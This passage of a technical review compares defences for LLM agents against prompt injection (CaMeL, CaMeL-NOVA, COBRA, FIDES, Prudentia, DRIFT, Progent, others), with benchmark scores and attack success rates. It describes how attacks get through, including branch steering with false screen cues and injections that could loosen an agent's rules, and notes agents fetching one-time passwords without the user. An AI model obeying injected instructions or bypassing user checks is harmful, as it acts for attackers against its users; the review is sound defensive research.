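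Such details have to come from untrusted pages, which makes both the planner's code and the policy checks more likely to fail. But missing details are not the whole explanation, because 11 of the 16 banking tasks also leave details open, and CaMeL lost only one to three banking tasks with four of the five models.

### Why these scores fall short of 77%

Part of the gap between this result and the CaMeL team's 77% must come from the planning model. An undefended GPT-4o-mini agent completes only 64 to 70% of AgentDojo's tasks, while Singh and Srinivasa give 84% for the team's undefended agent, which suggests that the team used a stronger model. When Ma and colleagues changed the model but kept the same code and policies, CaMeL's score went from 26% to 53%.

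A model planning for CaMeL must write a whole program in restricted Python without seeing any results, which seems to be a separate skill from ordinary tool use. DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 89% of the 57 tasks without a defence but only 39% with CaMeL, while GPT-5.4-mini completed 77% without a defence and 53% with CaMeL.

Tool descriptions matter too. A group that used AgentDojo's original ones, without the added result formats, would be asking the planner to guess them.

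Policies can also lower the score because AgentDojo normally has no simulated user to approve a call that a policy denies. A task that would need one click of approval in real use may therefore count as a failure. The published scores don't separate denied calls from programs that crashed or gave wrong answers.

Researchers also tend to adapt a test more carefully to their own system than to a rival's. SecureClaw's agent handles references such as EMAIL_REF_3 instead of real addresses, so its developers added a step that turns them back into the exact text AgentDojo requires. In a separate set of runs, SecureClaw completed 55 of the 97 tasks with this step and 45 without it. The step is a reasonable part of the system, but the difference shows how much a score can depend on fitting a design to the test.

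Measurements of IPIGuard also differ widely. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0.64% with GPT-4o-mini. *SecureClaw* reports 15.26% with the same model and number of cases, although its researchers used the developers' code and say they left the defence unchanged. The two evaluations may have used different versions of the software and the test.

A score of about 30% is credible for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, since two separate teams measured it. None of these AgentDojo tests used a leading model as the planner, so they neither confirm nor refute the 77%. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extend CaMeL instead of competing with it, have released their own version of the single-agent system and their test code. Other groups could use this release to check the disputed scores.

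### AgentDyn: tasks that change along the way

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because they think AgentDojo makes rigid defences look more practical than they are. They count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing the agent to change its plan. They also point out that AgentDojo contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence loses little by ignoring every third-party instruction. In real use, many of these instructions are harmless and necessary, such as a request to log in before paying.

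AgentDyn has 60 tasks, 20 each in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Pairing them with attackers' goals gives 560 attack cases. Every task requires planning along the way and includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must follow to succeed. The tasks are also longer and involve more software:

| Average per task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Tools available | 19.9 | 33.3 |
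| Applications involved | 1.4 | 3.2 |

In one GitHub example, the user says that John has just emailed about updating their repository and asks the agent to follow his instructions. A step-by-step agent can read the email and then follow the instructions. CaMeL's planner has the same difficulty with this request as with a to-do list, because it must write the plan without seeing the text that specifies the task.

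The table shows results with GPT-4o for every defence except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a language model trained to resist injections.

| Defence | Utility without attack (%) | Utility under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3 | 56.1 | 31.2 |
| Marking tool results as data (Spotlighting) | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
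| ProtectAI filter | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PIGuard filter | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 filter | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0 | 53.4 | 9.0 |
| Choosing tools from the request | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its attack success rate of zero doesn't show whether it is secure.

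Other defences also lost most of their usefulness. ProtectAI and PIGuard failed to distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones and removed both. Progent, which limits the agent's access to tools, often blocked tools that the agent needed later. DRIFT did better because it can depart from its first plan, but it still completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent.

In this test, these defences greatly reduced the newest models' performance and brought little measurable benefit. An undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent completed 71.7% of the tasks, and the standard attack succeeded in only 0.9% of cases. Attacks that the researchers tailored to each scenario succeeded in 3.0%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models, so these figures don't show that such models are safe without a defence.

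CaMeL's score of zero across 12 models could also be due to a problem with the set-up. Li and colleagues used the official code for each defence, but they don't say whether they wrote CaMeL policies for the new tools. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have required extensive policies for each area. The defence that chooses tools from the user's request completed five tasks with GPT-4o, so the necessary tools could be predicted from the request alone in at least a few cases. A program with suitable branches might have completed some of those tasks too.

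### Does AgentDojo flatter fixed plans?

Only six AgentDojo tasks need replanning, so CaMeL could fail all of them and still score 94% by completing the rest. A high score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a fixed plan can handle open-ended work.

However, the need to replan can't explain most of CaMeL's losses in the independent tests. In *SecureClaw*, CaMeL completed 39 fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Even if all six tasks that require replanning were among them, 33 would need another explanation. Those losses probably have the same causes that lower CaMeL's score generally, such as code written without seeing the data, unsuitable planning models, and policies that deny necessary calls.

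In the CaMeL team's own results, by contrast, the gap between 84% and 77% is about seven tasks, close to the number that need replanning. A strong planner with a careful set-up might therefore lose little except the tasks a fixed plan can't do. The published totals don't show whether CaMeL failed those particular tasks, so the match could be a coincidence.

AgentDojo also makes some attacks easier than they would be in practice. In the Dora task, the attacker's text appears in the main body of Dora's website, where an outsider normally couldn't write. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic because a defence can't tell whether Dora or an attacker wrote the instruction. On AgentDyn's web pages, an attacker can write only in the advertising space.

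Florian Tramèr, who worked on both CaMeL and AgentDojo, and two colleagues write in *Learning to Inject* (2026) that designs such as CaMeL and IPIGuard "sacrifice the flexibility that makes LLM agents useful in practice". They describe agents that reason over untrusted content as the more realistic setting. Their paper presents an attack on such agents, so it doesn't measure how much less useful CaMeL makes an agent.

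### Does AgentDyn resemble ordinary use?

AgentDyn shows what happens when a plan made in advance can't be complete, but not how often users make such requests. Li and colleagues selected all 60 tasks for this property. A rough calculation shows how much the frequency matters. If CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks but none of the six that need replanning, it completed about 82% of the rest. If a share $p$ of a user's requests needs replanning, and the other requests are about as hard as AgentDojo's, then

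$$\text{utility} \approx 0.82\,(1-p).$$

CaMeL would complete about 74% of requests if one in ten needed replanning, and 41% if half did. Developers can't determine from either test set which figure better fits a particular assistant.

Some of AgentDyn's obstacles would be easier to plan for with better tool descriptions. In one scenario, the bank stops any payment over $500 until the agent enters a one-time password sent by email. If the payment tool's description mentioned this rule, the planner could write a branch that finds the latest email from the bank and extracts the code when the bank asks for a password. John's instructions are harder to plan for because no tool description could reveal them.

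AgentDyn also rewards behaviour that many users might not want. Services normally use a one-time password to check that the account holder approves a payment, and an agent that fetches the code from the inbox without the user removes that check. In another scenario, Alice emails to ask for a new light bulb and includes the username and password for her shopping account. A careful assistant might check with the user before acting on either message, but the researchers told the agents to complete every task without asking for confirmation, because agents often stopped to ask and this lowered their scores.

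AgentDojo is also biased towards agents that act immediately. *Learning to Inject* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which the test isn't designed to handle. The paper suggests that training models to do this could be an effective defence.

CaMeL loses some of its usefulness on the requests that a fixed plan handles worst, and an undefended agent can be especially easy to hijack on these same requests. Ma and colleagues looked separately at AgentDojo tasks in which the user leaves the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. The standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 43.3% when the request specified everything. The higher figure comes from only 24 attack cases, and AgentDyn's daily-life tasks didn't show the same pattern.

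## CaMeL-NOVA: a fixed plan for operating a computer screen

The agents in AgentDojo and AgentDyn call tools with names such as "send email", so a planner can tell in advance what each call will do. A computer-use agent instead works through the same screen a person would use, looking at a screenshot, clicking or typing, and then looking again. CaMeL-NOVA applies CaMeL's design to this kind of agent, so its planner has to write out every click without seeing the screen. Hanna Foerster, Tom Blanchard and colleagues described the design in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, published in January 2026 and since revised.

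### Why clicks are hard to plan

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that a click has no fixed meaning. A click at the same position on the screen might open a product page, complete a purchase or delete an item. Many actions also stay hidden until the agent does something else, such as opening a menu.

The planner also has no information about the starting screen. One test task is to browse "the natural products database", with no mention that the browser is already open on Drugs.com. The database is a section of that site, reached through a page that lists drugs by category. Without this information, a planner may rely on what it learned in training. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, wrote a plan to search the web for other natural products databases.

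### Observe, verify, act

CaMeL-NOVA keeps CaMeL's split between a privileged planner and a quarantined model, but the quarantined model can also read screenshots. NOVA stands for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action", the three steps that the planner is instructed to repeat throughout the program it writes. The program first has the vision model describe the screen. A quarantined model then compares the description with what the planner predicted and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The program then follows the branch that the planner wrote for that answer.

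A much simplified plan for the Drugs.com task might be:

```
screen = describe_screen()
if compare(screen, "A cookie banner is visible") == "OK":
    button = find("Button that accepts cookies")
    if button is None:
        button = find_in_page_code("Accept", "button")
    if button is not None:
        click(button)

box = find("The website's own search box")
if box is not None:
    click(box)
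else:
    press("Ctrl+L")
type_text("natural products")
press("Enter")

screen = describe_screen()
if compare(screen, "The page lists natural products") == "OK":
    mark_done()
else:
    mark_fail()
```

If the website opens with a cookie banner, the comparison returns OK, the vision model gives the position of the accept button, and the program clicks there. If the vision model can't find the button in the screenshot, the program looks for it in the page's code. If there is no banner, the program goes straight to the search box. If it can't find a search box, it presses Ctrl+L to move to the browser's address bar and searches the web from there.

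The plan has no branch for a page that requires the user to log in. On such a page, the agent would type its search in the wrong place, and the final comparison would probably return FAIL.

CaMeL-NOVA keeps CaMeL's control-flow integrity, although the vision model's answers determine which branches run and where the agent clicks. It omits CaMeL's data policies because people would have to write them by hand for a huge number of possible screens. Enforcing a policy on clicks would also require working out what each click does.

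### How long the plans become

The table compares average plans for AgentDojo with plans for screen tasks, both with general instructions and with NOVA's.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screen, general instructions | Screen, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

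NOVA's plans have about one branch for every tool call, because nearly every action needs a fallback. Much of a plan therefore never runs. In the example above, an agent that finds the search box never uses the address bar. Plans for the Chrome browser were the longest, with about 51 calls and 52 branches, while plans for LibreOffice Writer, a word processor, had about 19 calls and 23 branches.

The extra branches made a large difference. Given three attempts at each of the same 60 tasks, the agent solved 11 with general instructions and 35 with NOVA's. With general instructions, the planner often left out checks and fallbacks, so one wrong click led to further errors, and the agent succeeded only on short tasks such as changing a font size.

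### Results on OSWorld

The NOVA team tested the design on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux computer with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. People complete about 72% of the tasks, according to the benchmark's website, *OSWorld*. The research organisation Epoch AI says in its review, also titled *OSWorld*, that most tasks need fewer than ten steps and about 15% need only a command line.

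The team first ran three undefended step-by-step agents, each with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. For each agent, it then ran CaMeL-NOVA on the tasks that agent had solved, using the same model for vision. UI-TARS and OpenCUA are small open models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The last three columns show the percentage of each agent's solved tasks that CaMeL-NOVA also solved.

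| Vision model | Tasks solved undefended | One attempt (%) | Three attempts (%) | Five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7 | 58.3 | 65.0 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9 | 48.7 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4 | 52.3 | 56.9 |

The paper's main claim is that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure compares Claude's score with CaMeL-NOVA after five attempts against the undefended agent's score after one. When both had one attempt, CaMeL-NOVA retained 28%. The 15-step limit also lowered the undefended Claude agent's OSWorld score to 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps.

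These scores use a measure called pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Claude solved 57% of tasks within five attempts and about 73% within 20. An agent with a 28.4% chance of success on every task would solve 81% within five attempts. Claude solved fewer because tasks differ in difficulty, and the planner fails almost every time on some of them.

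Pass@k is an upper bound on the success rate a user would get, because there may be no way to tell which attempt succeeded, and failed attempts may do harm. A test can start each attempt on a fresh copy of the computer, but in real use, a failed attempt might already have sent an email or overwritten a file.

The paper's other headline claim, an improvement of up to 19% for small open models, also depends on extra attempts. With UI-TARS, CaMeL-NOVA scored 29.0% on OSWorld after three attempts, a relative gain of 19% over the undefended agent's 24.4% after one. Both scores include 30 tasks that the team counted as successes by default. Of the other 339 tasks, the undefended agent solved 60, while CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 with one attempt and 77 with three.

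### The choice of planner

Changing the vision model made little difference on the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone. After five attempts, CaMeL-NOVA solved 39 of them with UI-TARS, 40 with OpenCUA and 41 with Claude. The NOVA team concludes that performance depends mainly on the planner. However, a small model had already solved all these tasks, so they were unlikely to reveal the advantage of a better vision model.

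Changing the planner mattered much more. The team tried nine planners on 17 of these tasks, with five attempts each. GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10, and the other seven solved between four and six each. Weaker planners tended to leave out fallbacks or lacked a good strategy for navigating a complicated program.

GPT-5's lead came from its later attempts. On the first attempt it solved three tasks, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved five. Gemini 3 Pro wrote similar plans each time, so it solved only one more task in its next four attempts.

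### A fairer comparison with step-by-step agents

A follow-up by some of the same researchers gives better evidence of how much planning without seeing the screen reduces performance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, which uses the same kind of branching plan but limits what each branch may do. They tested it on 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of the benchmark in which agents can also call named tools. Both designs had five attempts per task.

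| Step-by-step agent | Tasks solved | COBRA's planner and vision model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 85 | GPT-5 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 133 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 111 | GPT-5 and OpenCUA-32B | 120 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 152 | Kimi K2.5 for both | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 184 | Claude Sonnet 5 for both | 140 |

The gains in the first two rows came from setups that added GPT-5, a much stronger model, so they don't show that a fixed plan is better. When one strong model did both jobs, Kimi solved 39% fewer tasks and Claude 24% fewer. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of predicting what will be on the screen.

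The effect on task success varied widely by program. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 35 of 47 spreadsheet tasks when working step by step but only 14 with COBRA. In GIMP, it solved 16 of 26 tasks with a fixed plan, compared with 9 when working step by step.

COBRA also appears to do better than CaMeL-NOVA, solving 36 of 86 shared tasks compared with 22. This comparison is less fair because COBRA had five attempts per task to CaMeL-NOVA's three and could also call tools.

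One way to avoid choosing among several attempts is to merge their plans. In Zingrillo and colleagues' version, GPT-5 writes five plans with different strategies and combines them into one program, so the agent can try another route if one fails. This raised the number of tasks solved on the first attempt from 78 to 105, compared with 133 after five separate attempts. Merging cost $0.59 per task, compared with $0.33, including retries, for the standard method.

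Step-by-step agents have improved quickly in the meantime. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld. Tasks in the newer *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. CaMeL-NOVA already needs about 40 calls and 40 branches for the shorter tasks, so a complete plan for the new ones could be extremely long.

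### Token costs

The NOVA team measured token use on the 17 tasks from the planner comparison, with GPT-5 as the planner and up to five attempts for the defended agents. The costs exclude UI-TARS, which ran on the team's own hardware. In Fides-NOVA, a variant based on FIDES, the planner chooses one action at a time without seeing most results. The last two rows show versions with added cross-checks on the vision model's output.

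| Design | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Cost of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.80 | 0.01 | $0 |
| CaMeL-NOVA | 2.95 | 0.46 | $5.40 |
| Fides-NOVA | 51.72 | 1.87 | $76.07 |
| CaMeL-NOVA, page-code check | 8.44 | 0.61 | $11.57 |
| CaMeL-NOVA, page-code check and second vision model | 10.93 | 0.98 | $18.37 |

CaMeL-NOVA used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and Fides-NOVA used almost 30 times as many. Fides-NOVA sends the planner the full history before every action, whereas CaMeL-NOVA calls the planner once per attempt. Caching could narrow the gap.

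Despite its higher cost, Fides-NOVA solved only one more of the 60 UI-TARS tasks than CaMeL-NOVA after five attempts (40 versus 39), and it solved fewer on the first attempt (20 versus 25).

The planner accounted for $3.90 of CaMeL-NOVA's $5.40 cost, mainly because the long programs it writes as plans use many output tokens.

### Steering between planned branches

False visual cues on the screen can still steer the agent down a branch that the plan allows. The NOVA team tested two cross-checks against this branch steering. One compares the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code. The other has a second vision model, usually from a different company, check the screenshot for suspicious content.

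The cross-checks helped only partly. Each was tested in ten trials, against different attacks. The page-code check caught six attacks and raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks. The version with the second vision model caught five and raised false alarms on three of 17. Narrower checks would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. The team regards the checks as a best effort with no formal guarantee.

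A fixed plan by itself gives almost no protection against this kind of attack. In tests that Zingrillo and colleagues built for it, attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 cases against CaMeL-NOVA and 67 of 74 against a step-by-step agent.

COBRA limits the effects of each branch. Before the agent sees the screen, the planner lists the websites, operations and values that each branch may use. Ordinary software then checks every web request and tool call against that list. For example, if a branch permits a price of $40, the software blocks a request that contains $80. Because the software checks the request itself, it does not have to work out what a click means.

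None of the 199 attacks in the team's full test set succeeded against COBRA, and it blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless runs. The same team designed the tests and the defence, so independent tests would be more convincing. COBRA also depends on the planner to set the right limits. The planner did so in 28 of the 30 cases that the researchers checked by hand, but was too strict in one and too permissive in another.

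COBRA also needs an approved list of the operations that a website offers. Without one, it can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. In WASP, a test of prompt injection against web agents, 14 attacks misused an operation on a permitted site. All 14 succeeded without these lists, and none did with them. Few websites publish such lists. The team built a tool to draft them, and its drafts included every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks.

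If the user's request leaves out an important value, such as a delivery address, COBRA is designed to ask for it before starting so that it doesn't have to trust an address on the screen. In a separate test, it completed 10 of 11 such tasks when a simulated user supplied the missing value. When the simulated user instead told it to use the value on file, it stopped safely but completed none of the tasks.

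### Planning with named operations instead of clicks

Piet and colleagues argue that web agents should use named operations with documented inputs and effects, such as "add to cart", instead of clicks where possible. They studied WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and judged that a fixed program could handle all the tasks if every site had a complete set of such operations. For 81% of the tasks, the program wouldn't need a language model while it ran.

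Members of the same group then built an agent called Baya. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Baya on 581 WebArena tasks and against the attacks from WASP.

| Agent | Tasks completed (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8 | 0.0 | 327 |
| Step by step, browser and website operations | 66.7 | 16.2 | 87 |
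| Step by step, browser only | 55.1 | 25.5 | 60 |

Access to website operations accounts for about half of Baya's lead over the browser-only agent, since the same access also helped a step-by-step agent. Baya was much slower than both agents. It tests its program on made-up data before running it on the real site. If the program fails there, the planner receives a restricted error report and tries to fix the program.

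Baya avoids much of the uncertainty that makes CaMeL-NOVA's plans so long, but only on websites whose operations someone has defined in advance. Chow and colleagues had to define them by hand for each site, and Baya can't perform any they left out. They also don't try to stop an attacker from changing the outcome of a planned step, such as which product the agent buys.

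## FIDES and other designs that secure agents without a complete plan

Writing the whole plan in advance keeps injected instructions away from the planner, but it may be stricter than necessary. An attacker can influence the planner only through untrusted text that it reads. A planner that has read only the user's request and trusted results can therefore choose later tool calls as safely as the first, and it can change course when a trusted result is unexpected. If the planner does read untrusted text, the system can still block any later call that could do harm.

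*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design for an agent that chooses one action at a time, as ReAct does. FIDES hides untrusted results from the agent's planner and checks labels before each tool call.

### Hidden variables and labelled conversations

FIDES labels each value with a list of who may read it, much as CaMeL does. The label also records whether the value is trusted, but not its sources, which CaMeL's labels include. Anything computed from untrusted data is also untrusted.

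The conversation that the planner reads also has a label. In simpler designs, once an untrusted email enters the conversation, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, so a strict policy must block every later payment.

FIDES avoids this by checking each part of a tool result before adding it to the conversation. If a part would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner might see an email's date, for example, but not its body. It can still pass the body to another tool by using the variable's name.

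The planner can get information from hidden text in two ways. It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the text, and the answer goes into a new variable. It can also use a tool called inspect, which puts a variable's contents into the conversation. The conversation then takes on the variable's label.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if no untrusted data influenced it. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. Developers can adjust these rules for each input to a call, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but letting its text come from a web search.

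### The same request in CaMeL and FIDES

In one example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. CaMeL's planner would write a program for both outcomes before any email arrives:

```
emails = read_emails(3)
if query_quarantined_llm("Is there a meeting request?", emails, bool):
    event = query_quarantined_llm("Extract the details", emails, Event)
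    set_event(event)
```

FIDES works through the request one call at a time:

1. The planner calls the email tool and receives the name of a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether the emails include a meeting request, and requires a true-or-false answer.
3. It inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is true, it has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

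CaMeL's planner receives no information from the emails, while the FIDES planner receives one bit. In both designs, an attacker who writes one of the emails might cause a wrong answer or invent a meeting. But in CaMeL, "true" can only start the two calls inside the branch, while the FIDES planner chooses again among all its tools after seeing the answer. The attacker has little control over that choice, because "true" can't name a tool or a recipient.

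FIDES can also label a value with its type, which indicates how much information the value can carry. A true-or-false answer carries at most one bit and a choice among $n$ options at most $\log_2 n$ bits, while free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore let a true-or-false answer influence a consequential call but reject free text.

These bits add up over a long task. Ten true-or-false answers can distinguish 1,024 cases, so an attacker who controls all ten has considerable influence over the agent's path. This resembles branch steering in CaMeL, except that a developer can examine CaMeL's branches before the program runs, while the FIDES planner chooses its actions during the run.

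The planner could instead inspect the emails in full and obey an instruction hidden in them. The conversation would then be untrusted, so the policy would block the calendar call, even for a genuine meeting. The attacker could still influence any call that the policy treats as harmless.

Costa and colleagues prove that label checks can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose the agent makes a particular series of calls, and $g$ is their combined effect on the stored data. For any two sets of stored data $d_1$ and $d_2$ that contain the same public information, the property requires

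$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2).$$

The same calls must therefore result in the same public information, whatever the secrets are. The condition doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of calls. Noninterference would, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With the policies switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an undefended agent. With the policies on, AgentDojo recorded three successes, all on Slack, but the researchers excluded them after checking them by hand and reported zero. They excluded some cases because the policy allowed the action, such as sending Slack messages without links, so the zero depends partly on what counts as harm.

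The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there is no attack. The middle column is for a step-by-step agent that enforces the same policies but hides nothing from its planner.

| Area | Undefended (%) | Labels without hiding (%) | FIDES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

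Over all 97 tasks, this works out to about 79 for the undefended agent, 40 for labels without hiding, and 50 for FIDES. Hiding data lowered the score only in travel. Most travel tools were allowed to run in an untrusted conversation anyway, so making GPT-4o work with variables added difficulty for little benefit. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the FIDES travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

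These results don't test the restricted answers in the meeting example. Costa and colleagues left that feature out because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. They judged that in about 20 of the 97 tasks, the right calls or final answer depend on the data. Many of the banking failures came from requests to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocked the payment. FIDES can therefore fail on the same kind of request as an agent that follows a complete plan, although for a different reason.

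### Measuring autonomy by human approvals

Comparisons like this one require the defended agent to work without any human help, while the undefended agent may take any action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider such comparisons misleading because real agents often ask for approval before they act. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for instance, can read without asking but needs the user's permission for other tool calls. An agent with labels has to ask only when a call fails its policy check.

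Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also built FIDES, define autonomy as the share of consequential actions that an agent can take without approval while remaining secure. They report it through two related figures. Let $v_i$ be the number of calls in task $i$ that would need approval. The approval load is the sum of $v_i$ over all completed tasks. The completion rate with at most $k$ approvals per task is

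$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\left|\{i : \text{task } i \text{ is completed and } v_i \leq k\}\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks. TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent completes entirely by itself.

The agent Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planner each tool's policy and requiring it to justify opening a variable. Without the policies, the FIDES planner may open a variable unnecessarily and be blocked from making a later call. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which then counts as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten consequential actions, the user can give one endorsement instead of ten approvals.

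The table gives the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini. The agent without labels had to ask before every consequential call.

| Agent | Approval load | Completed without help (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.2 | 24.3 |
| Labels without hiding | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1 |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia's approval load was 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. With no limit on approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%).

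TCR@0 is the more reliable of the two figures. The approval load leaves out failed tasks, so an agent could lower it by failing the tasks that need the most approvals. The tests also assume that the user approves every legitimate call and would reject every attack, so they can't show whether people read requests more carefully when there are fewer. Endorsement makes each decision riskier, because a user who endorses a long email also endorses any instruction hidden in it.

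Prudentia did even better on WASP, where the agent uses a browser on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. It hid text written by other users but left the buttons and menus visible. Across four OpenAI models, the undefended agent was diverted by attacks in 15 to 61% of cases and needed 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. None of the attacks diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. It completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent in every comparison, and with o4-mini on Reddit it completed 63.9%, compared with 36.1% for the undefended agent.

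The WASP tasks suited this approach well. Users asked the agent only to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never had to read the hidden text to choose its next action. WASP therefore doesn't test how Prudentia handles requests that depend on what a page contains.

### DRIFT, Progent, AgentSys and SecureClaw

Other designs also let observations change what the agent does next. In some, an observation can change the agent's permissions as well.

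In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts with a plan but may depart from it. Before the agent reads anything, a planner lists the expected calls and the requirements for their inputs. The system automatically allows unlisted calls to tools that only read data. If a tool changes something or contacts an outsider, a second model judges whether the unlisted call fits the user's request. Approved calls join the list, so observations can change both the plan and the permissions. A third model looks for instructions in tool results that conflict with the user's request, and software removes them. The table shows what each part contributed on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

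| Version | Utility without attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.55 | 30.67 |
| Fixed list | 43.22 | 2.14 |
| Departures allowed | 58.48 | 5.41 |
| Departures allowed, conflicting instructions removed | 57.29 | 1.35 |

Allowing departures from the plan recovered three quarters of the lost utility but more than doubled the attack success rate. Removing instructions then brought the rate below its original level, but that step relies on a model to recognise them. Attacks designed to fool this model raised the success rate only to about 2%.

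*Progent* (2025) restricts an agent's tool calls without fixing its plan in advance. Its rules allow or forbid particular calls, for example by blocking requests to list private code repositories. A model can write the rules for each user request. After a tool call, one prompt asks the model whether the result requires a change to the rules, and a second has it write the new ones. An attacker has to get past both prompts, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the model must still ignore malicious instructions in the result. If the model follows them, the injection could loosen the rules meant to contain it.

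AgentSys limits what the main agent can read. Before each call, the main agent specifies which fields the answer should contain, such as a list of names and email addresses. A worker agent reads the raw result and returns a short structured answer, which the main agent uses to choose its next call. The worker may also call tools, but a validator model must approve any call that changes something. The validator receives the user's request and a record of calls, but not their results. Observations can change the plan, and a worker that has read an injection can request further actions, but AgentSys has no stored policy for it to rewrite. Isolation is incomplete because a text field can still contain an instruction. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the main agent checks only that the answer is a valid JSON object, so the requested fields aren't strictly enforced. Isolation without the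 validator or any filtering still kept the attack success rate at 2.19%.

In SecureClaw, observations can change the plan but not the permissions. A gateway stores sensitive results and gives the planner a reference and a short summary, such as an invoice's vendor, amount and due date. Ordinary code writes the summary by keeping up to eight fields, cutting each text field to 512 characters, and replacing email addresses and links with codes. The planner can use this information to choose any next call, but a separate executor carries out an action only if it exactly matches the request that the policy engine approved. A 512-character field could still contain an injection, so the policy has to stop any harmful action that follows. All four attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo used actions that the policy allowed. According to *SecureClaw*, three involved the wrong person or missing context,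 and one changed the wrong item in the user's workspace.

### The argument for secured replanning

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly by NVIDIA researchers, argues that general-purpose agents often have to replan. In one example, a user asks for a chart of last week's sales, but the planned request fails because the billing service has replaced the address it uses. An agent with a fixed plan may repeat the failed request, while a useful one would read the new documentation and change its code.

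A planner could add a branch for a retired address, but other tasks, such as repairing software, have too many possibilities to plan a branch for each. Xiang and colleagues also note that branches make an agent vulnerable to branch steering.

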